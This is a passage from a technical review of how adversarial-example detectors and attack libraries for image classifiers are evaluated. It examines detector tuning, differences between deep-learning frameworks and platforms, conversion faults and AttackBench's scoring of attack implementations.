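The gain is less certain elsewhere. On CIFAR-100 with ResNeXt50, the Mahalanobis AUROC against Carlini-Wagner rises from 86.33% to 91.36% in one table and falls from 98.24% to 97.84% in another. The higher pair looks more plausible, because the detector classified 95.38% of the test images correctly on the normal network with 2.5% false positives, and no ROC curve through that point can have an area below 91%. The two tables may describe different versions of the detector, since Karkar and colleagues computed the accuracy on an ensemble and the AUROC on a simpler model. On CIFAR-10, the regulariser raised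 the Mahalanobis detector's accuracy against Carlini-Wagner by 1.6 points when the detector was trained only on FGSM, and by 7.8 points when it was trained on Carlini-Wagner.

### Who tunes the rivals

Researchers who design a new detector usually also tune the detectors they compare it with, and they have less reason to tune those thoroughly. Craighero and colleagues tuned two parameters of their SVM separately at each layer, choosing from 147 combinations. For LID they chose one of nine values of k for all layers together, and for the Mahalanobis detector one of seven noise magnitudes. They followed the usual procedure for those two detectors, but the SVM could still be tuned more flexibly. The SVM also benefited from a preparatory step. On Carlini-Wagner images for the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, rescaling the activations so that all directions had equal variance raised its AUROC from 82.56% to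 90.24%. Without that step, it would have scored below the Mahalanobis detector's 87.42%.

Using a fixed value can be worse than searching a narrow range. Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021), in *SpectralDefense*, tested LID with k = 20 on CIFAR-10 and k = 10 on CIFAR-100. Craighero and colleagues included k = 10 in their search, but on CIFAR-100 the best value was between 70 and 90 for every attack on both networks. Harder and colleagues may therefore have underestimated LID on CIFAR-100, though their networks could differ from Craighero's. They also gave both competing detectors all the activation layers, while for their own method they used every other layer from the third onwards and switched classifiers where that improved the results.

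Researchers also differ in how they set the Mahalanobis detector's noise magnitude. Harder and colleagues fixed a value for each attack. Karkar and colleagues tried all the published values and reported the best result, which favours this rival detector if they chose the value on the test data. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, Craighero and colleagues found that the best magnitude was zero in five of six cases, so shifting the pixels did not help in those five.

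All of this assumes that the defender has examples of the attack to tune on. *Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that the Mahalanobis detector does best on FGSM and BIM but less well on attack types missing from the original Mahalanobis paper, and attributes this to a need for further tuning. The study's new detector wins on those missing attack types, but readers cannot tell how much of its lead would remain if the Mahalanobis detector were tuned further. By contrast, *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) reports that its detector loses to the Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-100 under Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool.

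### A bad port or a bad transfer?

A low score on a new network may mean that the new code contains a mistake, or that the code is correct but measures something that no longer separates adversarial images from clean ones. This is fairly easy to check for LID and kernel density because they only need activations, which anyone can save to a file and load in another framework.

The first check is to run the new code on the original network's activations, using the same adversarial images and data split. If LID does not come out near 98.94% on the 12-layer network, the port has an error. Comparing scores image by image is a stricter test than comparing AUROCs, since two programs can have the same AUROC but rank the images differently. Both programs must use the same random minibatches, or their LID values will differ even if the port is correct. Lee and colleagues omit the final inversion from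 their printed LID formula, so it gives the reciprocal of LID. This is probably a misprint, since they used existing code, and the same check would settle it. With one layer, using the reciprocal only reverses the ranking, but a weighted sum of reciprocals over several layers is a different detector.

The second check is to run the original code on activations from the new network. If it also gives about 80%, the port is correct and LID transfers badly to these networks and attacks. Restoring the original layers and attack code one at a time would then show which change is responsible. Neither Lee et al. nor Craighero et al. report either check.

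A correct port can still have poor settings, and a best value at the edge of the search range is a warning sign of this. In eight of their 24 cases, Craighero and colleagues selected k = 90, the largest value allowed. A much larger k would have required a minibatch of more than 100. For kernel density, Lee and colleagues searched bandwidths from 0.1 to 1. The Keras network for MNIST had needed a bandwidth of 3.79, so the best value for a DenseNet could easily lie outside that range.

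## What changes when only the framework or computing system changes

Lee and colleagues changed the target models and attack code when they moved LID to PyTorch, so their scores don't isolate the framework's effect. Researchers can test that effect in two ways. They can train the same network design from scratch in each framework and compare the resulting models, or they can train a network once, copy its weights to the other framework, and check whether the outputs change. Retraining always gives a somewhat different model, even in the same framework. Copying the weights should barely change the outputs, and a large change usually points to a fault in the conversion or in how images are passed to the network.

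Most studies that change only the framework or computing system measure accuracy or attack success rates rather than a detector's AUROC, so their results are only indirect evidence about AUROC.

### Training the same design in different frameworks

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study towards Characterizing Deep Learning Development and Deployment*, trained seven network designs in TensorFlow, PyTorch, Microsoft's CNTK and Apache's MXNet. They matched the training settings across frameworks. For LeNet-1, for example, all four used the same optimiser, a learning rate of 0.05, batches of 128 images and 200 passes through the data. They trained each network five times per framework and kept the one with the highest validation accuracy. These are the test accuracies of the four image classifiers:

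| Network and dataset | TensorFlow | CNTK | PyTorch | MXNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1, MNIST | 98.90% | 98.89% | 98.88% | 98.96% |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 99.30% | 99.30% | 99.21% | 99.27% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 82.66% | 82.93% | 83.85% | 84.33% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 84.70% | 82.77% | 86.12% | 86.52% |

On MNIST, the frameworks are within 0.1 points of each other. On CIFAR-10, the gap between the best and worst frameworks is 1.7 points for ResNet-20 and 3.8 points for VGG-16.

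Guo and colleagues then attacked the image classifiers, using 1,000 images per dataset that all of them classified correctly. They used FGSM, an attack that alters single pixels, and the Boundary attack, which starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original while it stays misclassified. The Boundary attack succeeded every time on every model. To combine the three attacks into one figure, they rescaled the success rates S for each attack A so that the most robust framework gets 0 and the least robust gets 1, and added up the results:

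P(m, A) = (S(m, A) − min) / (max − min), and R(m) = P(m, A₁) + P(m, A₂) + P(m, A₃)

P is 0 when all frameworks have the same success rate, as with the Boundary attack. A low R means a robust model. CNTK had the lowest R on LeNet-1 (0.01), LeNet-5 (0.00) and VGG-16 (0.02), and the PyTorch and MXNet models tended to be the most vulnerable.

R discards the size of the differences. Success rates of 60.0%, 60.2%, 60.4% and 60.5% give P values of 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1, and so do success rates of 10%, 42%, 74% and 90%. An R near zero shows that CNTK came first on nearly every attack, but its lead could be large or trivial.

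Three other studies rank frameworks differently. *An Orchestrated Empirical Study on Deep Learning Frameworks and Platforms* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2018) applied the same attacks and indicator to TensorFlow, Theano and Torch, PyTorch's predecessor. *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2018) used FGSM to attack MNIST models from four frameworks. *An Empirical Study of Challenges in Converting Deep Learning Models* (2022) compared Keras, which runs on top of TensorFlow, with PyTorch, using FGSM and the Boundary attack.

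| Study | Network | More robust | More vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, 2018 | MNIST classifier | Torch, Caffe | TensorFlow, Theano |
| Guo and colleagues, 2018 | LeNet-1 | Torch | Theano |
| | LeNet-5 | Theano | Torch |
| | ResNet-20 | TensorFlow | not stated |
| | VGG-16 | TensorFlow | Torch |
| Guo and colleagues, 2019 | LeNet-1, LeNet-5, VGG-16 | CNTK | PyTorch, MXNet |
| *Challenges in Converting Deep Learning Models*, 2022 | LeNet-5, ResNet-18 | PyTorch | Keras |

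Torch is the most robust framework on LeNet-1 but the least robust on LeNet-5, although both are small networks for the same dataset. PyTorch is among the weakest frameworks in 2019 but ahead of Keras in 2022. If frameworks had a stable effect on robustness, we would expect more consistent rankings, even allowing for new software versions.

Another problem with the 2022 comparison is that its Keras and PyTorch versions of LeNet-5 and VGG-16 were evidently different networks. After conversion to a common file format that stores little besides the weights, LeNet-5 takes up 0.57 MB in the Keras version and 0.25 MB in the PyTorch version. For VGG-16 the sizes are 35.8 MB and 515.2 MB, so the PyTorch network has about 14 times as many weights. Only the ResNet-18 files match in size, at 44.7 MB each, but the networks' test accuracies still differ, at 86.0% for Keras and 81.7% for PyTorch.

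### Framework or random seed?

Training starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order, so even two networks trained in the same framework differ in how easily an attack fools them. To attribute a difference to the framework, a study has to show that the difference is larger than this variation. In 2019, Guo and colleagues trained five networks per framework but attacked only the best one, so they couldn't measure how much robustness varied within a framework. They repeated each attack ten times, but that only averages out the randomness of the attack. In 2018, Guo and colleagues also attacked one selected network per framework, and Wei and colleagues mention no repeated training in their comparison. Setting the same seed in every framework doesn't remove the variation from training, because frameworks generate and use random numbers differently and the networks still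 start from different weights.

*Challenges in Converting Deep Learning Models* reports averages over ten trained networks per framework, all of which were attacked. Chance differences between single networks are therefore less likely to explain its result, but the unequal network sizes still could.

*Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) cites earlier measurements of variation within a framework, in which deliberate randomness, such as the starting weights, changed a model's accuracy by up to 10.8%, even after the researchers had removed the weaker models. Implementation factors alone (software and hardware differences, with everything else fixed) changed it by up to 2.9%. The ResNet-20 range across four frameworks is smaller than either figure, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Both figures are maxima over many models, however, so they do not prove that the framework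 has no effect. Accuracy on a single class varied by up to 52.4%, so two networks with similar overall accuracy can behave very differently on one kind of image.

Part of this variation remains even with a fixed seed. GPUs add long lists of numbers in parallel, in an order that may change from run to run, and the order affects how floating-point sums are rounded. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, evaluated from left to right, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding, but 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. Over thousands of training steps, these rounding differences lead to different weights. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) reports on 50 training runs of a ResNet-50 that shared one seed and 50 that used different seeds. The standard deviation of test accuracy with one seed was 74% of that with different seeds, so fixing the seed removed only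 about a quarter of the spread.

*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) describes a protocol for separating these sources of randomness. The experimenter gives each source its own seed, then trains perhaps 100 networks, varying one seed and holding the others constant. Operations that accept no seed, such as those in Nvidia's cuDNN library, run in deterministic mode while a seed is being varied. The same method would work for frameworks if the experimenter trained many networks in each, attacked all of them, and compared the gap between frameworks with the spread within each one.

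Wei and colleagues also found that changing the training length within one framework altered which images were vulnerable, as changing the framework did, which is a reason not to overstate the framework's effect. With a saliency-map attack on TensorFlow models, the digits 1 and 9 were easiest to attack after 10 passes through the training data, and the digits 1 and 6 after 30 passes.

### Running the same weights elsewhere

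A converter can copy a trained network into another framework, so differences in training don't affect the comparison. In 2018, Guo and colleagues trained networks in Theano and moved them to Torch and TensorFlow with the converter MMdnn. All predictions on the test data stayed the same.

In 2019, Guo and colleagues used the same tool to move TensorFlow models to the other three frameworks. Most accuracies again stayed the same, but ResNet-20's accuracy fell from 82.66% to 74.35% in CNTK. To find out why, they compared the two versions' outputs layer by layer on images that the versions classified differently. For one image, a value after the first activation layer was 2.50329142 in TensorFlow and 2.50329163 in CNTK. At the last layer, the output for class 0 was 5.76 in TensorFlow and 1.92 in CNTK, and the prediction changed from class 0 to class 8. The researchers concluded that small computing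 differences had grown from layer to layer.

A conversion fault seems more likely. Rounding differences in the seventh digit would have to grow by a factor of several million over 20 layers, and they grew far less when the same network was converted to PyTorch or MXNet. Guo and colleagues also found an almost identical pattern when they ran ResNet-20 in a web browser. The first layer's outputs agreed to about seven digits, the last layer's did not, and accuracy fell from 82.66% to 77.08% in all three browsers they tried. The developers of TensorFlow.js, the browser version of TensorFlow, confirmed a bug in its handling of 1 × 1 convolutions. A faulty operation that first occurs a few layers into the network would leave the first layer's outputs correct but make the later ones wrong.

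*Challenges in Converting Deep Learning Models* tests two formats for moving trained networks: ONNX, an open exchange format, and CoreML, Apple's format for running models on its devices. With ONNX, the average output error on clean images was about 0.000002 or less, and no clean image changed class. With CoreML, accuracy on clean images changed by at most 0.03 points, but for Keras-trained image classifiers the results under attack were drastically different. These are the shares of adversarial images that the original and the CoreML version classified differently:

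| Network and attack | Trained in Keras | Trained in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, FGSM | 92.27% | 0.02% |
| LeNet-5, Boundary | 69.24% | 1.83% |
| ResNet-18, FGSM | 89.01% | 0% |
| ResNet-18, Boundary | 87.25% | 0% |

For the Keras models, the success rate of FGSM rose from 46% to 90% on LeNet-5 and from 43% to 89% on ResNet-18. The study treats this as a loss of robustness but does not establish a cause. A model that guessed at random among ten classes would also be wrong 90% of the time. The CoreML models may therefore have received the adversarial images in the wrong form, for example with pixels on a different scale, but the clean images in the correct form.

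Eslami Abyane and Hemmati (2021), in *Robustness Analysis of Deep Learning Frameworks on Mobile Platforms*, ran three ImageNet classifiers on a desktop and then on an Android phone, with TensorFlow Lite and PyTorch Mobile. They made all adversarial images on the desktop from 3,000 photographs that every model classified correctly, and saved them as PNG files. Attack success rates were nearly the same on both systems in most cases. The main exception was the Boundary attack on MobileNetV2 in PyTorch, whose success rate was 12.5% lower on the phone. This attack stops as close to the decision boundary as it can, so a very small difference in computation can move an image back to the correct side.

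Their comparison of TensorFlow with PyTorch does not isolate the framework's effect, because they downloaded separately trained weights for each. Which framework was more robust varied with the architecture and the attack, as it did in the studies where researchers trained their own models.

Saving the images as PNG files also changed them, because the attack code uses floating-point pixel values and these files store whole numbers from 0 to 255. The Boundary attack's images fool the models by construction before saving, but many no longer did after rounding. If the paper's FGSM limit of ε = 0.005 refers to pixels between 0 and 1, it equals 1.275 grey levels, which rounding reduces to 1, making the saved perturbation about a fifth smaller than ε suggests.

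The largest effect came from quantisation, which stores a network's numbers with 8 bits instead of 32 so that the network runs faster. Eslami Abyane and Hemmati found that it lowered the success rate of every attack on every model. The median drop was 3.55 points for FGSM, 2.43 for BIM and 23.77 for the Boundary attack. They suggest quantisation as a low-overhead defence, but they made the adversarial images for the unquantised models, so an attacker who targets the quantised model directly might succeed as often as before.

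Tests on ordinary images can miss such differences. In 2019, Guo and colleagues ran a quantised ResNet-20 on three Android phones. On two of them, its accuracy on the normal CIFAR-10 test set was 83.06%, compared with 83.05% for the original model on a server. They then generated 28,000 altered images with tools designed to find inputs on which two versions of a model disagree. Accuracy on these images was 77.70% on the server and 73.49% with the quantised version. Adversarial images are more like these altered images than ordinary ones, because many of them lie close to a decision boundary. Equal accuracy on clean images is therefore weak evidence that a detector will behave the same way on both platforms.

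### Where the differences come from

Some differences arise because frameworks have different defaults for the same layer. Keras draws the starting weights of a fully connected layer uniformly from the range ±√(6 / (inputs + outputs)), while PyTorch uses ±1/√inputs. For a layer with 512 inputs and 10 outputs, the limits are ±0.107 and ±0.044. A programmer who copies the layer sizes and learning rate but keeps the new framework's default initialisation therefore starts training with weights drawn from a different range.

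Batch normalisation differs between Keras and PyTorch in two ways that are easy to miss. During training, it rescales activations using the mean and variance of the current batch, and it keeps running averages of both for use after training. In Keras, momentum is the weight given to the old average, with a default of 0.99. In PyTorch, it is the weight given to the new batch, with a default of 0.1, so anyone who copies 0.99 from Keras gets averages that depend almost entirely on the last batch. Both frameworks also add a small constant to the variance before dividing by its square root, 0.001 in Keras and 0.00001 in PyTorch. The effect is negligible for a channel with a variance of 1, but for one with a variance of 0.001 the PyTorch output is 41% larger.

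Differences in padding are harder to notice because the output has the right shape either way. When a 3 × 3 filter moves in steps of two across an image 32 pixels wide, TensorFlow's "same" setting adds one column of zeros on the right, while the usual PyTorch setting adds one on each side. Both give an output 16 columns wide, but the filter positions differ by one pixel, so copied weights load without an error and produce wrong activations. This fault would be consistent with ResNet-20's drop in accuracy in CNTK, since that network first uses steps of two some way past the first layer, but Guo and colleagues did not trace the cause.

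The uncertainty measurement of Feinman and colleagues classifies each image 50 times with dropout switched on, but in PyTorch the usual command before testing a model switches dropout off. All 50 passes agree, so every image has an uncertainty of zero, and the detector's AUROC is exactly 0.5 because every clean image ties with every adversarial one. Switching the whole model back to training mode restores dropout, but it also makes batch normalisation use the current batch's statistics, so an image's score depends on the other images in its batch. If the experimenter runs clean and adversarial images in separate batches, the detector may pick up differences between the batches that would not exist in real use.

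Other differences arise before the image reaches the network:

- **Decoding.** *SysNoise* (2023) reports that common image libraries turn the same JPEG file into different pixel values, partly because some use a faster approximation when they decompress it, and that accuracy drops if the decoder differs from the one used in training. *MLModelScope* (2020) found that two popular libraries, PIL and OpenCV, also convert colours differently.
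- **Resizing.** Two libraries can use the same named method and still disagree. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) compares Pillow with OpenCV and finds differences large enough to cause wrong predictions. In *ML-EXray* (2021), the wrong resizing function changes the accuracy of image classifiers by 1–3%.
- **Channel order.** Some models expect red, green and blue, others the reverse. *Comparison and Benchmarking of AI Models and Frameworks on Mobile Devices* (2020) found that this and input scaling affect accuracy much more than resizing does.
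- **Type conversion.** *MLModelScope* notes that the order of conversion and scaling matters. If a program subtracts a mean of 128 from a pixel of 100 while both are still unsigned bytes, the result is 228 instead of −28.

Decoding and resizing hardly matter for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which come as ready-made arrays of pixels, but they can affect any comparison on ImageNet.

Input scaling can also change the strength of an adversarial attack. The models that Eslami Abyane and Hemmati used take inputs on different scales. For TensorFlow's MobileNetV2, pixel values are centred and divided by 127.5. For TensorFlow's ResNet50, only a mean is subtracted, and for the PyTorch models, values are divided by 255 and then by about 0.23. If attack code applied an ε of 0.005 to the scaled input, the perturbation would be 0.64 grey levels for MobileNetV2, 0.005 for ResNet50 and about 0.29 for the PyTorch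 models. Eslami Abyane and Hemmati report similar FGSM success rates on the phone for TensorFlow's MobileNetV2 (77%) and ResNet50 (74%), so their code probably did not make this mistake, but readers cannot check for it in a paper that gives only ε.

### What this means for AUROC

A faithful conversion should leave the AUROC of most detectors unchanged. When outputs differ by a millionth, only images with almost equal scores can swap ranks. Rounding in the framework is therefore unlikely to explain the AUROC gaps of up to 0.19 between the 2021 Keras and PyTorch environments. Differences in training, settings or input handling could explain them.

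Changing the system can also lower the AUROC by making some attacks fail, if those failed attacks stay in the test set. If 24% of previously successful attacks fail after the change, an AUROC of 0.95 could fall to about 0.84. Researchers who remove failed attacks need to do so again after every change of system, because an image that fooled the model in Keras may not fool it in PyTorch.

For retrained models, the attack's success rate is a poor predictor of AUROC. FGSM may fool two networks equally often but push images much further past the decision boundary in one than in the other, and many detectors respond to that distance. Measuring the framework's effect on AUROC would require testing detectors on several networks trained in each framework.

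### AmI, a detector whose results changed with its settings and system

Some direct evidence comes from AmI ("Attacks Meet Interpretability"), a detector from a 2018 paper by Tao and colleagues. Ma and Ye (2025) re-ran it with the original code and data in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*.

AmI protects a face-recognition network. It assumes that a correct prediction should depend on features that people understand, such as eyes, nose and mouth. It first identifies the neurons that respond to these features, which Tao and colleagues call witnesses. It then makes a second version of the network with stronger witnesses and weaker other neurons, and flags an image if the two versions name different people. For a witness neuron with activation v, the new value is

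v′ = ε·v + (1 − exp(−(v − min) / (β·σ)))·v

Here σ is the standard deviation of the witness activations, and min is presumably the smallest of them. The defaults are ε = 1.15 (unrelated to the size of an attack) and β = 60. They multiply a witness activation three standard deviations above the minimum by 1.20, while β = 5 multiplies it by 1.60. For the other neurons, the default weakening reduces an activation three standard deviations above the witnesses' mean by only about 3%.

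According to Ma and Ye, Tao and colleagues do not define β, and the default value does not reproduce the published results. The published detection rates for two versions of an attack that places a patch on the face were 97% and 98%. Ma and Ye obtained 19% and 40% with the default β = 60, and matched the published rates exactly with β = 8. They also matched the other four published rates, but each attack required a different β: 12 for FGSM, 14 for BIM, and 19 and 16.5 for two attacks with printed glasses. A defender would therefore have to know the attack in advance to choose the right β.

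Lowering β works much like lowering a detection threshold. It makes the second network differ more from the first, so the two disagree more often on every kind of image. Ma and Ye say little about the drawback, but it is visible in their counts for 6,705 images from a Carlini-Wagner attack. With β = 60, they obtained results for only 4,264 of the images.

| | β = 60 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Images that fooled the original network | 13 | 1,320 |
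| Flagged among these | 10 (77%) | 1,320 (100%) |
| Images that the original network classified correctly | 4,251 | 5,385 |
| Flagged among these | 10 (0.2%) | 4,948 (92%) |

With β = 5, AmI detects every successful attack but also flags 92% of harmless images. For a detector with binary output, AUROC is the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates, because ties count half. AmI's AUROC is therefore 0.54 for β = 5, barely better than guessing, and 0.88 for β = 60, although the latter is based on 13 successful attacks. The images in the bottom half of the table are apparently failed attacks, so the false-positive rate on unmodified photographs could be lower.

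The same counts weaken one of Ma and Ye's conclusions. Carlini reported in 2019 that AmI does not withstand Carlini-Wagner attacks. Ma and Ye reply that AmI with β = 5 detects the three images in their data that the default version missed, but a detector that flags nearly everything would catch them too. An attacker who knew the new β could also make new images to evade it.

Ma and Ye say that AmI's original test set contained only adversarial examples, so false positives went unmeasured. The abstract of the 2018 paper mentions a false-positive rate on benign inputs, so the criticism may apply only to part of the evaluation. Where it applies, it is serious, because without benign images you can't tell a good value of β from one that flags every image.

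Ma and Ye also ran AmI on three combinations of operating system and framework. By their count, it detected two of three adversarial images with PyTorch on Windows, two of four with PyTorch on a Mac, and none of four with Caffe on Linux. These samples are too small to support their conclusion that AmI depends heavily on the system. Even if AmI had the same detection rate on the Mac and on Linux, a split as uneven as two and zero would occur about 43% of the time.

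The individual images are more informative than the rates. The adversarial versions of two faces fooled the network on the Mac and on Linux but were classified correctly on Windows, so the systems differed in which attacks succeeded as well as in which ones AmI caught. On Windows, AmI flagged all three images that the network classified correctly. Two other adversarial images escaped AmI in Caffe but not in PyTorch on Windows or the Mac. Ma and Ye suspect that this is because the Caffe and PyTorch versions of the face network differ in accuracy, which would mean that the two frameworks were not running equivalent models. They ran Caffe only on Linux and PyTorch only on Windows and the Mac, so the framework never changed without the operating system changing too. Converting the Caffe weights to PyTorch and running both versions on the Linux machine, with the same images and the same β, would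 show whether the framework matters.

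## Attack libraries: the same named attack, different adversarial examples

Zhao and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of 0.998 on Carlini-Wagner images for CIFAR-10 generated with the attack library Foolbox, and 0.918 on those generated with another library, CleverHans. The target model also changed, so the attack code may not have caused the difference. It could have, though, because tests on fixed target models show that libraries often produce different adversarial examples under the same attack name.

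### How AttackBench scores an attack

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared six libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, AdvLib, ART, TorchAttacks and DeepRobust) with one another and, where they could get it, with the original code from each attack's inventors. They used five target models for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. The 102 "attacks" in their follow-up, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), are implementations of about 20 attacks, with the L1 and L2 versions of an attack counted separately. All 102 ran on CIFAR-10, but only 35 on ImageNet.

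Each attack may make up to 2,000 queries per image. A forward pass, which gives a prediction, and a backward pass, which gives a gradient, each count as one query, so an attack that needs one of each per step gets 1,000 steps. A wrapper around the target model counts the queries. After 2,000 queries on an image, the wrapper returns the correct class and a gradient of zero, so the attack code keeps running but makes no more progress. The wrapper also saves the best adversarial example the attack has found, regardless of what the attack returns.

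Because FGSM and PGD need a fixed ε, the benchmark runs them repeatedly on each image. It doubles or halves ε until the attack succeeds at one value and fails at another, then bisects between them.

The result for each image is a distance d, the size of the smallest successful perturbation. The attack's success rate at ε is the share of images with d ≤ ε. One minus that share is the model's robust accuracy. Plotted against ε, it starts at the accuracy on clean images and falls as ε grows, and it falls sooner under a better attack. Cinà and colleagues also draw a curve for an ideal attack by taking, for each image, the smallest d that any of the attacks found. If ε₀ is the point where this ideal curve reaches zero, the optimality score is

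ξ = (ρ·ε₀ − A) / (ρ·ε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is the accuracy on clean images, A is the area under the attack's curve from 0 to ε₀, and A* is the area under the ideal curve. An attack's global score is its average ξ over the models.

The formula is simpler than it looks. The area under a curve is the mean distance over all images, counting 0 for images that the model misclassifies without an attack and ε₀ for images on which the attack fails. The accuracy ρ then cancels, which leaves

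ξ = (ε₀ − m) / (ε₀ − m*)

where m and m* are the mean distances for the attack and the ideal attack over the images that the model originally classified correctly. Suppose the ideal distances for four images are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so that ε₀ = 4 and m* = 2.5. An attack that needs 2, 2 and 3 for the first three images and fails on the fourth has m = 2.75 and a score of 1.25 / 1.5, or 83%. An attack can lose points by failing or by making its perturbations too large. The score does not separate the two, although they can affect a detector in different ways.

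### The Carlini-Wagner attack in five libraries

These results are for the L2 form of the attack on three of the CIFAR-10 models. Each of the last three columns gives the success rate with no limit on perturbation size, followed by the optimality score.

| Library | Forward and backward passes, undefended model | Undefended model | Adversarial training for unseen attacks | Adversarial training with data augmentation |
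|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 999 + 999 | 100%, 96.0 | 100%, 81.3 | 99.9%, 94.4 |
| Foolbox | 780 + 780 | 100%, 95.8 | 100%, 77.0 | 100%, 94.4 |
| CleverHans | 1000 + 1000 | 100%, 95.5 | 100%, 95.2 | 99.2%, 95.5 |
| ART | 475 + 1524 | 99.5%, 84.8 | 99.4%, 88.6 | 61.2%, 68.8 |
| TorchAttacks | 201 + 201 | 100%, 65.3 | 100%, 44.8 | 72.9%, 84.4 |

ART's version computes the gradients of two logits separately, using two backward passes when one would be enough, so it completes fewer steps within the same budget. TorchAttacks used only about 400 of its 2,000 queries on the undefended model but still fooled the model on every image, so its low score there must come from larger perturbations. For example, if ε₀ were 0.4 and the ideal mean distance were 0.1, a score of 96.0 would correspond to a mean distance of 0.11 and a score of 65.3 to 0.20.

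Foolbox and CleverHans have almost the same scores on two of these models but differ by 18 points on the third. Cinà and colleagues had to change most libraries' defaults for this attack because the usual search for the constant c, with 10,000 steps per round, would have exceeded the budget. The table therefore can't show why Zhao and colleagues got such different AUROCs with the two libraries, but it suggests that the settings and the target model mattered at least as much as the library.

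### Auto-PGD: restarts and losses

Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. By default it starts from five random points in ART and from one in the original code. On CIFAR-10, the original scores 90.9 in L1 and 97.5 in L∞, and ART's version scores 25.6 and 77.5. On the undefended model the L∞ gap is small, 99.0 to 93.2, but on the model trained with data augmentation it is 98.4 to 63.5. (The follow-up credits the 90.9 to AdvLib. The scores for the individual models average about 91 for the original code and 81 for AdvLib, so the 2024 attribution looks right.)

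Cinà and colleagues attribute the gap to how the attack uses its queries. Five restarts at one value of ε use up queries that the benchmark could have used to try smaller values. A typical detector experiment fixes ε and doesn't count queries, so extra restarts can only add successes, as long as the code keeps the earlier ones. The default of five restarts that makes ART's Auto-PGD look weak in AttackBench could therefore make it the stronger attack in a paper on detectors.

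On ImageNet, AdvLib's version scores far higher than the original, with 95.9 against 36.2 in L2 and 97.0 against 39.1 in L∞. The original code used cross-entropy, the usual training loss, while AdvLib defaults to the difference-of-logits ratio. This loss divides the correct class's lead over the best other class by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves it unchanged. Cinà and colleagues point to this difference but do not report a test that changes only the loss. On four of the five CIFAR-10 models, the two implementations score within about three points of each other in both norms, so the loss may not be the whole cause.

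*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) provides a cleaner comparison, running Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy and logit-ratio losses against the same defences, on 100 images each. A network trained with defensive distillation had 99% accuracy under the cross-entropy version and 0% under the logit-ratio version. A defence built from adversarial-example detectors had 3% accuracy under cross-entropy and 68% under the logit ratio. Neither loss is always stronger, and "Auto-PGD, default settings" could mean either.

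### Errors that stop the program and errors that don't

Cinà and colleagues announce five programming errors and describe three that crash an attack:

- The original code of the Brendel-Bethge attack, which walks along the decision boundary, crashes unless its starting points all fool the model.
- TorchAttacks' DeepFool stops with an indexing error if any image in the batch has a label equal to the number of classes. With ten classes numbered from 0 to 9, no valid label has that value, so the description may refer to the last class.
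- Foolbox's L0 version of the fast minimum-norm attack crashes when it tries to bring the perturbation back within its limits.

They also note a missing feature: only AdvLib lets the user set a separate ε for each image.

A researcher will at least notice a crash. But if they work around it by dropping the images that caused it, a whole class might be missing from the test set, which could still affect the AUROC.

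Silent errors in attack libraries are more dangerous than visible ones. Pintor and colleagues found that PGD in CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and TorchAttacks 3.2.6 returns the last image it reached, even if that image no longer fools the model and an earlier one did. On two defences with noisy gradients, PGD discarded a successful example for 23% and 33% of the images. This did not happen on an undefended network or an ordinary adversarially trained one, so it probably had little effect on most detector results from CIFAR-10. AttackBench cannot show the problem because its wrapper saves the best example found. Its scores measure how well an attack searches, while a detector is tested on the images that the attack returns.

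Batch size can also matter. In AttackBench's main experiments on CIFAR-10, with 128 images per batch, TorchAttacks' Auto-PGD made one forward pass per image and no backward passes, so it never attacked. In a separate test with one image at a time, it succeeded on every image and scored about 98.5 in L∞. Its score in the main tables is still 66 on the undefended model, although the formula should produce zero for an attack that finds no adversarial examples. Low scores in those tables are therefore not always reliable.

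Some researchers write their own PGD and leave out part of the algorithm. The original test of the detector-based defence above used a PGD with the raw gradient instead of its sign. The gradients were so small that the attack hardly changed the images, and the defence kept an accuracy of 77%. When Pintor and colleagues restored the sign and raised the number of iterations from 50 to 100, the defence's accuracy fell to 1%.

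### From the attack code to the AUROC

AttackBench contains no detectors, so any link from its results to AUROC is an inference. The likely effects depend on what the detector responds to:

| Change in the adversarial images | Possible cause in the code | Detector that responds to the perturbation | Detector that responds to closeness to the decision boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| More failed attacks, kept in the test set | too few steps, missing sign, last image returned | AUROC falls, less so if failed images carry a large perturbation | AUROC falls |
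| Larger perturbations | short search for c, larger ε | AUROC rises | AUROC falls if the images also lie deeper in the wrong class |
| Higher confidence in the wrong class | loss that keeps rewarding confidence, no early stop | AUROC rises if the perturbation also grows | AUROC falls |
| Images just across the boundary | early stop, thorough search for the smallest perturbation | AUROC falls | AUROC rises |

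A failed attack's effect on AUROC depends on what the library returns. Pintor and colleagues note that AutoAttack, a fixed bundle of attacks that includes Auto-PGD, returns the original image when it finds no adversarial example. If the researcher keeps these originals as positives, a detector's AUROC on them is 0.5 apart from sampling error, whereas failed PGD images still carry a perturbation.

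Optimality scores also mean different things for different attacks. For Carlini-Wagner, a low score with 100% success means that a detector would receive images with larger perturbations. For PGD at a fixed ε, a better implementation fools the model more often and may push images further into the wrong class, but it doesn't return smaller perturbations.

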